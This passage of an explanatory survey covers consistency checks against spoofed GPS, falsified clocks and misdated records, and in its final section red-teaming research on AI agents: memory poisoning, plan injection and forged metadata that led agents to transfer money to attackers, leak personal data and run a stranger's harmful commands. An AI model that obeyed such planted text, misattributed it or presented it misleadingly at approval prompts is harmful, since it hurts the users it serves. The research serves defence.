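The predictions came from each ship's own earlier broadcasts, so this stage could show that a track was impossible but not why. A second stage compared the ships with one another, because a strong false signal shifts the reported position of every vessel in the area at once, while a broken transmitter or a captain who falsifies the ship's broadcasts affects only one. The researchers identified 31 persistent hotspots from more than 17,000 episodes, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. The MSC Antonia later ran aground at one of the hotspots, where spoofing was already under way in January 2025.

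Raymaker and colleagues chose the 5 km limit because honest errors can reach hundreds of metres, and a tighter limit would have caused more false alarms. The method is better suited to mapping large-scale interference than to protecting one ship, since a displacement of 2 km, which the limit would miss, is enough to put a ship on a reef. It also depends on the attacker hitting many ships, because an attack on a single ship looks the same as a faulty transmitter.

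### Cross-checking on a phone

The Guardian Positioning System makes a similar comparison within one phone, using radio sources instead of ships. It extends *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), an established method in which a receiver computes its position from different groups of satellites and looks for groups that disagree. Liu and Papadimitratos added Wi-Fi, cell towers, Bluetooth and internet delay. They assume that an attacker could compromise any of these sources but cannot block every genuine transmitter nearby, so some groups will contain only genuine signals.

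The software forms many small groups of signals within each source and computes a position from each group. It uses the motion sensors to smooth these positions, so that they change no faster than the phone can move. It then represents each position as a bell curve, centred on that position and wider when the measurement is less certain. It takes the height of every curve at the position the phone is reporting, subtracts the geometric mean of these heights from 1, and raises an alarm if the difference is above a threshold.

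The geometric mean gives a single strong disagreement a lot of weight. If nine groups give a height of 0.9 and the tenth gives 0.0001, the ordinary mean is 0.81, which looks like agreement, but the geometric mean is only 0.36. The software averages within each source first, then across sources, so a source with hundreds of groups doesn't outweigh one with a few.

The researchers tested the new check on 68 drives at Jammertest, where the attacks targeted satellite signals, and on three walks of about 1.5 km in Stockholm. For the walks, they simulated a coordinated attack by playing false satellite signals to a phone in a shielded box and merging Wi-Fi, cell and Bluetooth recordings from another route into the data. They compared the checks at false positive rates between 5 and 10 per cent. On the drives, the new check improved the true positive rate by 18 to 24 per cent over checks that used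 Google's fused position or the Wi-Fi and cell position alone. On the walks, the improvement reached 58 per cent, but that comparison excluded Google's service because it gave no valid position inside the box. The new check detected an attack after four seconds on average.

The coordinated study repeated the test under more realistic conditions, with five new walks on which a phone received false satellite signals by cable and false Wi-Fi beacons over the air. It also reports that, on the drives, the check caught about 80 per cent of the spoofed intervals at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and about 90 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. The false positive rates apply to short intervals of time, so even at 5 per cent, a phone that checked every second would interrupt an honest user several times a minute. A service would have to wait for several alarms in a row, which would slow detection.

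In one of the attacks on the walks, the false position started at the true one and drifted about 150 metres away over roughly ten minutes. Liu and Papadimitratos report that the Kalman filter could hardly detect this kind of spoofing, in which the position drifted at about 0.25 metres per second, half the step in the example above. An earlier method of theirs also did badly on the walks, because it relied on Wi-Fi, and the false Wi-Fi position matched the false satellite position. The new check caught 41 to 48 per cent more.

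Finding the true position during an attack is harder than detecting the attack. On the walks, the recovered position had a median error of 33 metres, compared with 96 metres for Google's. On the drives, Google's median error was smaller, at 34 metres compared with 75, but Google's average error was larger.

The researchers also proved how many false signals the method can tolerate if measurement errors are negligible. Groups with only genuine signals must outnumber groups that include a false signal but still produce a plausible position. With ten access points, two of them false, there are 219 of the first kind and 92 of the second, so the method recovers the true position. With three false access points, the counts are 99 and about 175, and recovery is no longer guaranteed. More sources help, so the method suits cities better than the countryside or the sea, where there are few.

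The proof and the experiments also assume that the attacker cannot change the software that computes the position. This is reasonable if the phone's owner is the victim, but a ghost driver owns the phone and can switch on the test-location setting or remove the check. A company that wants to catch dishonest drivers therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the driver's phone, such as the position of the passenger's phone.

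### Drones and self-driving cars

Researchers at East Texas A&M University have tested whether a drone's motion alone can reveal GPS spoofing (Harrison, 2026, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*). They used recordings of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone one fixed false location, while others gave it coordinates that changed over time. The team trained eight models to classify short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal without GPS data, and kept 22 whole flights back for testing.

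The best models had already been trained on large collections of other time-series data. One of them, Chronos, scored 97.5 per cent with only ten consecutive readings. The score combines the share of abnormal stretches the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The model isn't given the reported position, so it cannot compare it with anything. It presumably recognises how a drone moves when it responds to a false position, for instance by correcting a course that was already right. If so, it should do best against abrupt attacks and worst against a slow drift that the drone follows smoothly, but the published score doesn't separate the two. The score also comes from flights of which more than half were under attack, and it would be lower where attacks are rare. The researchers have not yet run the check on a drone in flight.

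Self-driving cars have better sensors. A typical car uses a filter to combine satellite positions with readings from motion sensors and a laser scanner (lidar), which matches the surroundings against a detailed map. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) showed that false satellite signals can still mislead this combination, which had looked like sufficient protection. The filter weights each source by how certain it seems at that moment. When the laser and motion readings become less certain, the satellite position dominates, and a false one can pull the car's estimated position away from its true one. The correct laser readings then lie so far from the estimate that the filter discards them as errors. In simulations on recorded drives, the attack moved the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91 per cent.

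The residual test made this attack worse by rejecting the evidence that could have corrected the estimate. Gao and Li described a refinement of the slow approach in 2022, aimed at receivers that combine satellite signals with motion-sensor data. It varies the false signal slowly enough to avoid several anti-spoofing checks at once.

Liu and Papadimitratos found in both of their studies that it is difficult to take over a phone's satellite reception smoothly, which helps defenders. The attacks that worked reliably jammed the genuine signals first or began before the receiver had found them. The drift may pass every residual test, but a sudden loss of signal just before it is a reason to distrust the positions that follow. Tunnels also block the signal, so it would be impractical for a car to stop at every loss. It can instead give satellite data less weight until other sources confirm it.

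Another defence is a second set of satellites. The company Xona operates a test satellite in low orbit whose signals are about 100 times stronger than those of GPS. Cockfield reports that it also receives GPS signals and checks that the two systems agree. An attacker would need to overpower both.

### Crowd-sourced maps

Navigation apps estimate traffic from their users' phones. If many phones on a road move slowly, the apps show a traffic jam and send other drivers elsewhere. An attacker can therefore make an app show a false jam by adding slow-moving phones.

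Gang Wang and colleagues did this to the navigation app Waze with simulated vehicles (*Ghost Riders*, 2018). A single vehicle could report false congestion and cause the app to reroute other users. With many vehicles, the researchers could also track real drivers, because Waze showed users who else was nearby. Each vehicle reported a smooth and plausible journey, so a residual test on its positions would not have detected the deception.

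The researchers proposed detecting simulated vehicles by checking for records of physical encounters with other phones. Two real phones that pass each other can exchange a short-range radio message and keep a signed record of the meeting. These records connect real phones into a large network. Simulated vehicles can fake meetings with one another, but they have few links to real phones, so the map company can identify them as an isolated cluster. In the researchers' simulations, this greatly reduced the effect of the attack. However, honest users would have to let the company record which phones they have been near.

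In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart holding 99 phones along an empty street, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. The phones were on that street and moving at the speed they reported. Data from satellites, Wi-Fi, cell towers and motion sensors would have been consistent, and signed records of meetings would have confirmed that the phones existed. A location check could not have caught the trick, because every position was true and the error was in inferring 99 slow cars from 99 slow phones.

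To check that inference, a system would have to test whether the phones are far enough apart to be in separate cars. In a single lane, 99 queuing cars take up roughly 700 metres, while 99 phones in a handcart take up about one. Satellite errors of 5 or 10 metres are too small to hide that difference. The check would also flag a full bus, which carries dozens of phones in a small space, but this false positive is harmless for a traffic map because a bus should count as one vehicle.

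## Time: false clocks, backdated records and misdated photographs

Calculating travel speed or satellite position requires accurate times, and so do many decisions. A door pass or a website's security certificate expires on a set date. An auditor needs to know whether an approval came before or after the payment, and a newsroom needs to know how old a photograph is.

Attackers falsify time in three main ways. They can set a machine's clock back so that an expired permission becomes valid again, backdate a record, or *replay* a genuine message, such as yesterday's command to unlock a door.

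### Comparing time servers

A computer's clock drifts, so the computer regularly asks time servers on the internet for a correction, using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). It sends a request at t₁ and receives the reply at t₄, both by its own clock. The server stamps the request's arrival as t₂ and the reply's departure as t₃. The computer then estimates its clock error as

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

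The estimate is exact if the request and the reply take equally long. An attacker on the network path who delays only the reply by 200 ms shifts the estimate by 100 ms. The shift cannot exceed half the round-trip time, so the computer can limit the error by ignoring slow replies.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, describes an attack in which an attacker uses a handful of malicious time servers in the public pool to disrupt clocks across entire countries.

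The usual defence is to query several servers. A standard NTP client queries up to four, while a hardened client, Chronos, queries many more, discards the top and bottom thirds of the answers and averages the rest. With 15 servers, it drops the five earliest times and the five latest. If at most five servers give false times, all the remaining answers fall within the range given by the honest servers. According to *Pitfalls of Provably Secure Systems in Internet The Case of Chronos-NTP* (2020), the designers calculated that even an attacker able to alter network traffic would need 20 years to shift a Chronos clock by 100 ms.

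That calculation assumes that most of the servers are honest. The client finds them through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) demonstrated attacks that redirect the client to servers the attacker runs. These servers all report the same false time, so Chronos has no outliers to discard, and fifteen servers from one falsified DNS answer provide no more independent evidence than one.

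*A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Mizrahi and Schapira, 2024) specifies a later version, Khronos, which runs as a watchdog beside the ordinary NTP client.

### Signed time

A server can also sign its answers, so that nobody on the path can alter them or impersonate the server. Network Time Security (NTS) adds this protection to NTP. *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025) combines the two defences in a design for a company network. The system queries three servers and, if a majority agree, adopts the time from the one with the shortest delay. The design specifies NTS, but the prototype's time software did not support it.

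Before a computer can trust signed time from a server, it has to check that the server's certificate hasn't expired, which already requires knowing the date. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a protocol that works even when the computer starts with no estimate of the time.

The computer sends a random value, and the server signs it together with the time. The computer then derives a new random value from this reply and sends it to a second server. The second server must have signed later, because its answer depends on the first server's reply. If the second server's time is clearly earlier than the first's, at least one server is wrong, and the computer has signed proof of the contradiction. An earlier draft, IETF's *Roughtime* (2021), points out that NTS authenticates the server but leaves no such evidence.

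### One-time values against replay

An old message still has a valid signature, so checking the signature does not reveal a replay. The receiver can instead require a one-time value:

1. The receiver sends the sender a new random value.
2. The sender signs the message together with that value.
3. The receiver checks the signature and confirms that the value is the one it just sent.
4. The receiver deletes the value, so that it cannot work twice.

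Yesterday's unlock command contains yesterday's value and fails at step 3.

Some systems avoid the extra exchange by putting the time in each message and rejecting any message more than, say, five minutes old. The defence then depends on the receiver's clock. If an attacker sets that clock back to noon yesterday, the receiver will again accept a command recorded at noon yesterday.

Neither method stops a live relay, such as the attack on car keys, because the distant key's answer is fresh.

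### Time zones

A website can check a user's claimed location by looking up the time zone that applies there on that date, reading the device's time zone from the browser, and flagging any difference. This catches an attacker who rents an Oslo address but leaves the laptop on Singapore time.

The clock's offset alone is weak evidence of location. Oslo and Lagos are both one hour ahead of Greenwich in winter. In summer Oslo moves its clocks forward and Lagos doesn't, so a site that checks the browser's offset for dates in both January and July can tell them apart. An attacker who changes the zone setting itself passes both tests.

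Some honest users also fail the check, because travellers may keep their laptops on home time and a VPN user's IP address may be several time zones away. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for further verification, and a match provides little assurance.

### A two-sided bound on a record's age

Someone can type a false date into a record even when the system clock is correct. Two public services can help narrow down when the record was made. One publishes an unpredictable random number every minute. The other keeps a log in which anyone can add entries but nobody can change or remove them.

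Suppose an inspector includes the random number published at 10:00 on 3 March in a report. Nobody knew that number earlier, so the inspector finished the report after 10:00. The inspector then adds the report's fingerprint, a hash of its text, to the log at 10:07. The finished report must have existed by then. Its age is now known to within seven minutes, whatever date is typed at the top:

time of the random number < time of the record < time of the log entry

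The two bounds prevent different kinds of false dating. Someone who writes a report in June and dates it to March can copy a random number from March, because old numbers stay public, but cannot add the report's fingerprint to the March log. Someone who wants to pass off a March report as written in June cannot show that it contained the June number when it was written, because that number did not exist in March.

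The lower bound applies only to the finished file, since anyone can paste an old photograph into a new report along with today's number. The upper bound does not prevent selective disclosure. A forecaster could log 1,000 different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

Signed timestamps have failed in practice as well. C2PA, a standard for signed records of where a media file came from, relies on outside authorities to certify the time of signing. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) found that an attacker can replace or modify these timestamps without detection, and that software that conforms to the standard may accept timestamps that contradict each other.

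Most records come with neither a random number nor a log entry, but a record can't have been created later than its first known copy. *Trouble With Time* (2026) applied this limit to 2,000 files from EMBER2024, a dataset for training malware detectors. Program files usually contain a build date, which the developer can change. A simple rule marked 671 of these dates as obviously bad. For the other 1,329, a statistical model compared the build date with the date the file was first seen, and estimated an average probability of 40 per cent that the build date was true. The average over all 2,000 files was 26 per cent.

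Some of these dates were not faked deliberately, because some build tools write meaningless dates. The model also treats a gap of several years as a sign of a false date, so it would misjudge an old program that had a correct date but was discovered late.

### Checking a photograph against its scene

A camera stores the date and time in the image file, and free software can change them. Shadows in the photograph are independent evidence of the date. At midday in Oslo, at latitude 59.9°, the sun is 90 − 59.9 + 23.4 = 53.5° above the horizon at the June solstice and 90 − 59.9 − 23.4 = 6.7° at the December solstice. A two-metre post then casts a shadow of 2 / tan 53.5° = 1.5 metres in June and 2 / tan 6.7° = 17 metres in December, so a midday photograph of Oslo with short shadows cannot be from December.

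Few photographs show a vertical object with a measurable shadow, and the sun follows almost the same path in late April as in late August. Padilha, Salem and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to judge the whole scene (*Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation*, 2021). The network receives the photograph, the claimed month and hour, the coordinates, and a satellite image of the place. It converts each input into a list of 128 numbers, combines the lists, and outputs the probability that the claimed time is false.

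The network also estimates 40 attributes of the scene, such as snow, fog and darkness, once from the photograph alone and once from the place and claimed time. If the photograph looks dark and snowy but the claimed time implies a sunny August morning, the difference helps a person understand the verdict.

The researchers used about 300,000 outdoor photographs, a third from 50 fixed webcams and the rest from smartphones. They made a false version of each test photograph by replacing its month and hour with those of another, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 81.1 per cent of the time, compared with 59.0 per cent for an earlier method. Without location information, its accuracy fell to 67.5 per cent, because snow in December is normal in Norway but suspicious in Australia.

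Some of that success came from familiar cameras. Accuracy was 67.9 per cent when the test photographs came only from cameras absent from the training data. The network caught fewer than 20 per cent of timestamp shifts of a single hour or month, but more than 75 per cent of those that moved a photograph to another season or part of the day. Further training on small shifts improved their detection but reduced overall accuracy to 77.8 per cent.

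The check's accuracy of 67.9 per cent is too low for screening photographs in bulk. If 100 of 10,000 photographs have false dates, and the network's error rate is the same for false and correct dates, it flags 68 of the misdated photographs and about 3,180 of the correctly dated ones. Only about 2 per cent of the flagged photographs then have false dates.

The network also does not check the year. Padilha and colleagues mention a campaign that spread fear by recirculating terror news from past years, but their method would not flag a photograph taken in March 2016 and dated March 2019.

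### Newer ways to date photographs

*GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) estimates the month and hour of a photograph directly, without needing the location. On webcams not in its training data, its average errors were 1.40 months and 2.72 hours. The researchers adapted Padilha's method to the same task, supplied the true location, and measured errors of 1.62 months and 3.61 hours. Random guesses would be off by 3 months and 6 hours on average. With an average error of nearly three hours, *GT-Loc* would still miss most small falsifications of the time.

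General-purpose models that read images have the same difficulty. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, alongside geology and geography graduates. The graduates named the time to within an hour for 58 per cent of the photographs, and the best model did so for 34 per cent. The best model named the correct month for 48 per cent, and the graduates for 46 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

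*GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) tests how well models can estimate the year a photograph was taken, using 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years. A model scores 1 for the exact year, and the score falls towards 0 as the error grows. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.88, and the best open model scored 0.59. The photographs came from an online guessing game and often contain telling details, such as a sign that mentions one of the Beatles, so an ordinary street scene would probably be harder to date.

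A recycled news picture is often easier to expose with a search. *Fact-Checking at Scale* (2025) describes a system that looks for earlier copies of an image online and reads the dates of the pages that carry them. A copy from 2016 proves that the picture is not from 2019. If investigators have other pictures from the same camera, they can also use defects that build up in its sensor over the years to place the picture in chronological order among the others. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) reviews these methods.

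### How language models learn the date

A language model has no clock, so many chat systems write the current date into the *system prompt*, hidden text that the model reads before the user's message. The model relies on this date, which will be wrong if the server's clock is wrong. For example, if the prompt gives a May date in July, the model will treat a permission that expired in June as valid.

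Two studies from 2026 changed only this date and measured the effect on questions whose answers don't depend on it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on four benchmarks. Switching between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6 per cent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes mostly cancelled out, so total scores moved by only about 2 percentage points.

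*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst day reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. A large gap is expected between the best and worst of 366 days, and no date was consistently better than another. Changing the date added noise to the scores, much as rewording the system prompt did.

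An attacker who chooses the date can do more damage. Zahran and colleagues searched for harmful dates in any year and found some that lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by up to 36.5 points. Much of the loss came from refusals, in which the models often said the date made no sense. With dates such as 1963, the smaller Llama model also refused 18 to 22 per cent of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 6 per cent. The other four models showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

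The date also affected the results of safety tests. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had tricked the smaller Llama model into harmful answers on one date and reran them on eight other plausible dates. Between 68 and 85 per cent still worked, depending on the date. The researchers consider clock control a narrow form of attack, because anyone who can change a server's clock can usually do more serious damage in other ways.

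Neither study tested decisions that should depend on the date, such as whether a permission has expired. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues came closer in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). They gave AI agents conversations with a time gap before the last question and tested whether the agents looked up the answer again or reused the old one. A stock price goes stale in seconds, while a published regulation may stay valid for months. Human annotators decided which choice was right. Without timestamps, the agents scored about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. With correct timestamps on every message, no model exceeded 65 per cent.

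A correct date in the context is therefore not enough. A safer design has ordinary code compare the expiry date with a verified clock and give the model only the result.

A tool's result can go out of date before the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies agents that check a file or a web service's answer and use it later, after an attacker has had time to change it. Automated detection was at most 25 per cent accurate on 66 realistic tasks. A set of countermeasures, which included combining the check and the use into one step, cut the time available to the attacker by 95 per cent. *ChronosAttack* (2026) describes an attacker who changes only the time at which each tool's result reaches the agent. The content stays genuine, so checking it cannot detect the attack unless the system also has a trustworthy record of when each tool produced its result.

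## False records in the working context of AI agents

An AI agent may read other false facts besides a wrong date. Agents also act on emails, web pages, comments, the results of earlier steps and notes from past sessions, and an outsider can often write to at least one of these.

### How an agent reads its context

An agent's language model chooses which tools to call, and ordinary software runs them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the usual loop:

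1. The software gives the model a text with the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. If the agent has a memory, the software adds notes from earlier sessions.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, such as a request to read the latest email.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model gives a final answer.

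The model therefore receives everything as one text. Only labels and punctuation show where the user's request ends and an email begins, or which words are the sender's name and which are the message, and the model can misread them. A conventional mail program, by contrast, keeps the sender's name in a separate field that the message cannot change.

Patlan and colleagues write the context at step t as

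cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

where p is the user's prompt, d is external data, k is fixed knowledge from the developer and h is the history of interactions. Given cₜ, the model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions. The agent carries out the most probable sequence, aₜ, and the result goes into the next context:

cₜ₊₁ = F(cₜ, aₜ)

An attacker can add false material to any of the four parts.

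| Part | How false material gets in |
|---|---|
| Prompt (p) | The attacker is one of the agent's users, or supplies text that a user pastes in |
| External data (d) | The attacker publishes a web page, sends an email or posts a comment that the agent later reads |
| Fixed knowledge (k) | The attacker changes the developer's files |
| History (h) | The attacker gets into the memory database, or sends the agent something that it saves by itself |

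False material in the history lasts longest, because F carries the history forward into later contexts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates a user's preference so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an attacker. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the false preference might leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has dropped out of its context.

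### Instruction errors and trust errors

Most research on attacks against agents concerns *prompt injection*, mainly the form in which the model treats data as an instruction. For example, an agent reads an email containing an instruction to forward confidential messages, and it abandons the user's task and forwards them.

A second error is mistaking untrusted data for trusted data. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended, and the agent wrongly attributes a stranger's comment to the maintainer. The agent then tries to carry out the programmer's request but applies the stranger's fix.

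Choi and colleagues express the difference with four symbols. I stands for the instructions and T for trusted data, which the tool itself produces, such as the sender's address. U stands for untrusted data, which outsiders can write, such as the body of an email. A is the attacker's text, and it always arrives as part of U. In an instruction error, the model behaves as if A had been part of I:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

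In a trust error, the model behaves as if A had been part of T:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

Developers have put most of their effort into preventing the first error. They train models to ignore commands in data, and they add filters that look for such commands. Neither measure is designed for a trust error, in which the attacker's text need not contain a command. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request will also find nothing wrong, because the agent is still doing the user's task.

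### Planted memories

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it manage more than 25 million dollars in assets. ElizaOS keeps a single conversation history for all users and platforms, so that a bot can, for instance, remind an online community of its earlier decisions. As a result, a bot serving one user also reads messages from others.

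Patlan and colleagues began with a simple instruction attack. They replied to a bot on X and asked it to send a small sum to "my other account", and the bot transferred real money. They then labelled all text from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped this attack.

The label did not stop an attack through the bot's memory. On Discord, the researchers sent the bot a message containing a fake record of an earlier conversation in which the bot had agreed to send all transfers to one address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer on a test network, the bot sent the money to the attacker's address.

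The invented record exploits both errors by presenting an instruction as something the bot has already accepted. Patlan and colleagues suggest that this is why tools for detecting prompt injection work poorly here, since those tools check for orders rather than reports of earlier agreements.

To measure the effect, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 attack cases. The tasks include transfers, trades and votes in online organisations. They placed the same false statements either in external data or in retrieved memory. They gave the external-data attacks an advantage by adding persuasive wording and the user's name, but the memory attacks still succeeded more often on all four models. On the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory attacks succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time, while external-data attacks almost never worked.

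The other models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates do not describe current models. The benchmark also inserted the false memories directly into the agent's context, so the 55.1 per cent success rate does not account for the difficulty of getting a false memory stored and retrieved.

Detectors gave little protection against planted memories. The best of three missed about half of them, and another raised false alarms on 40 per cent of harmless tasks. Further training worked much better. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of memory attacks and ordinary tasks, and the success rate of 121 attacks fell from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks. However, the tests used only single-step tasks, and both the training and the test attacks concerned cryptocurrency, so a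 different kind of false record might succeed more often.

### Planted plans

Some agents keep no history between sessions but write a plan at the start of each one. *Context manipulation attacks*, a 2025 study of web-browsing agents, tested whether an attacker could mislead such an agent by adding steps to its plan. The researchers call this *plan injection*.

The researchers tested two agents. Agent-E has a planner, which reviews the plan after every step, and a separate component that operates the browser. Browser-use has no separate plan, so the researchers altered its stored history instead. Both agents used GPT-4o, except for Agent-E's browser component, which used the smaller GPT-4o mini.

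In one test, the agents worked on 45 web tasks while the attacker tried to make them send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. The researchers had added security instructions and labels around external data. These defences greatly reduced ordinary prompt injection, but false plans still succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts on Agent-E, and false history in up to 63 per cent on Browser-use. Plan injection was up to three times as successful as comparable prompt attacks.

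Attacks succeeded more often when the false step fitted the user's task better. In a second test, on Agent-E alone, attacks using false steps unrelated to the task never obtained private data. The success rate was 35.6 per cent for steps on the same topic and 53.3 per cent for steps that gave a plausible reason for needing the data.

False steps on the same topic changed the agent's answer to 94.7 per cent of opinion questions but only 18.7 per cent of factual ones. A false answer to a factual question conflicts with the web pages the agent reads and with what the model learned in training, which gives the agent evidence against the plan. It has much less evidence against an opinion, such as the claim that some product is the most influential ever made.

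A prompt attacker only has to publish a web page, but an attacker who wants to change a plan has to reach the place where the agent stores it, for example through a malicious browser extension or an insecure cloud service. The threefold difference shows that agents give more weight to text in their own plans, but plan injection may not be the greater danger in practice because it requires more access. The researchers' first experiments also suggested that models with stronger reasoning resist plan injection better.

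### What later tests found

Studies from 2026 tested newer models and followed each false memory through three stages. The chance that an attack succeeds is

P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who has no access to the assistant's memory and controls only a document the user shows to the assistant. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. GPT-5.5 saved the false fact in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts, and Kimi-K2.6 in 95 per cent. When an assistant retrieved a false memory in a later session, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

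Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped most attacks at the first stage by not saving the false memory. It saved the memory in only 15 of the 200 tests where it was meant to influence later actions. Even if the model had retrieved and acted on all 15, the attack would have succeeded in only 7.5 per cent of those tests. GPT-5.5 saved false memories 99.8 per cent of the time, so its safety depends almost entirely on the two later stages, retrieval and action.

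Newer models are not always safer than older ones. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) found GPT-5 more resistant than earlier generations, but the later GPT-5.5 stored the attacker's address in 37 of 40 runs.

An agent's design also affects how well it resists these attacks. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents stored an average of 98 per cent of false entries, and the attacks led to the intended action about 60 per cent of the time. For ExpeL, the most resistant design, that rate ranged from 28 to 63 per cent depending on the model.

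Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems in November 2026, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. They planted a false text in the result of a single tool call, then let the agent continue with its ordinary tasks. The benchmark contains 155 such task series. All five systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Adapting the text to each memory system raised attack success by about 2 to 31 per cent.

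They also tracked how false memories spread. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, and that record also contains the false content. Deleting the original entry does not remove these copies.

Some earlier results probably overstated the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) examined an attack that had reportedly planted false memories in over 95 per cent of attempts, and noted that the attack's inventors had tested it mostly in idealised settings. The newer studies assume more realistic access for the attacker, but they still use simulated tasks.

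### Forged metadata

*Metadata* is information about a piece of data, such as the sender of an email or the author of a comment. An agent often needs metadata to decide what to rely on. The email service supplies the sender's address, and outsiders write only the message.

Choi and colleagues insert text that imitates another record into an email. A mail program still processes the message as one email from a stranger, but a language model may interpret it as two, the second apparently from somebody the user knows. Conventional software would misread the structure only if the attacker reproduced its punctuation exactly, but language models often accepted rough imitations.

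This attack lies on the border between context manipulation and evasion. The stranger's real address is still in the text, so a flawless model would notice that the second email is inside the first. A false memory can be harder to recognise. If the memory system doesn't record who wrote each entry, even a flawless model may be unable to tell a false entry from a genuine one.

The researchers tested six models from the second half of 2025: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave the models emails, calendars, file lists and comments in JSON, a common format for labelled data, and asked questions such as who wrote the first comment. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attacks that forged a complete record, but in only 11.8 to 20 per cent of those that forged a few loose fields. On simplified web pages,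 where the attacker forged a button's identifier, attacks succeeded 33.3 to 100 per cent of the time.

Removing punctuation from outsiders' text cut the JSON rates to 3 per cent or less but also damaged web addresses and file paths that the models needed. Accuracy on questions without an attack fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent.

The researchers then tested complete agents, all using GPT-5.2, with 108 forged-data attacks and 935 instruction attacks. With no added defence, 0.2 per cent of the instruction attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1 per cent of the forged-data attacks. With each added defence, instruction attacks stayed between 0 and 0.7 per cent, but most defences did much less against forged data:

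| Added defence | How it works | Successful forged-data attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Looks for planted commands in incoming text | 50.0% |
| Output check | Uses another model to test whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Restricted actions | Limits what each tool may do | 22.2% |

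The input filter caught 326 of the instruction attacks but none of the forged records. Only a system that strictly tracked the source of every value stopped all the forged-data attacks, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent.

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attacks on commercial products. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI attributed a stranger's comment to a project's maintainer and ran the harmful command it recommended. They also approved a proposed code change without looking at the real code, because its description contained text forged to look like the result of their own inspection. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender.

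The browser agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser clicked a button the attacker chose. ChatGPT Atlas did not, because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict. These demonstrations show that the attacks work on real products, but not how often they succeed.

Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. The researchers do not report any resulting changes to the vendors' products. The news site Forkast reported that the flaws had no CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for known software vulnerabilities.

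### Asking the user to confirm

By default, all three coding agents ask the user before they run a command, but this did not prevent the attacks. In the false maintainer case, Claude Code described the harmful software package as the maintainer's suggestion when it asked for approval. When it was about to accept the malicious code change, it gave only the change's number. Claude in Chrome named the website where it was about to click, but not the button.

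Asking the user to confirm an action works as a consistency check only if the user has evidence that did not come from the agent. Someone who has the correct payment address on an invoice can compare it with the address on the screen. But a programmer who asked the agent to find out what the maintainer recommended has only the agent's account, and if it is false, even a careful programmer may approve the command for the same reason the agent proposed it.

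*When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas's account of the ElizaOS study for general readers, explains that the bot asked for permission but still offered the attacker's address as the default. A user who expects a routine transfer may not compare a long string of characters with the original, and so may miss an error they could have spotted.

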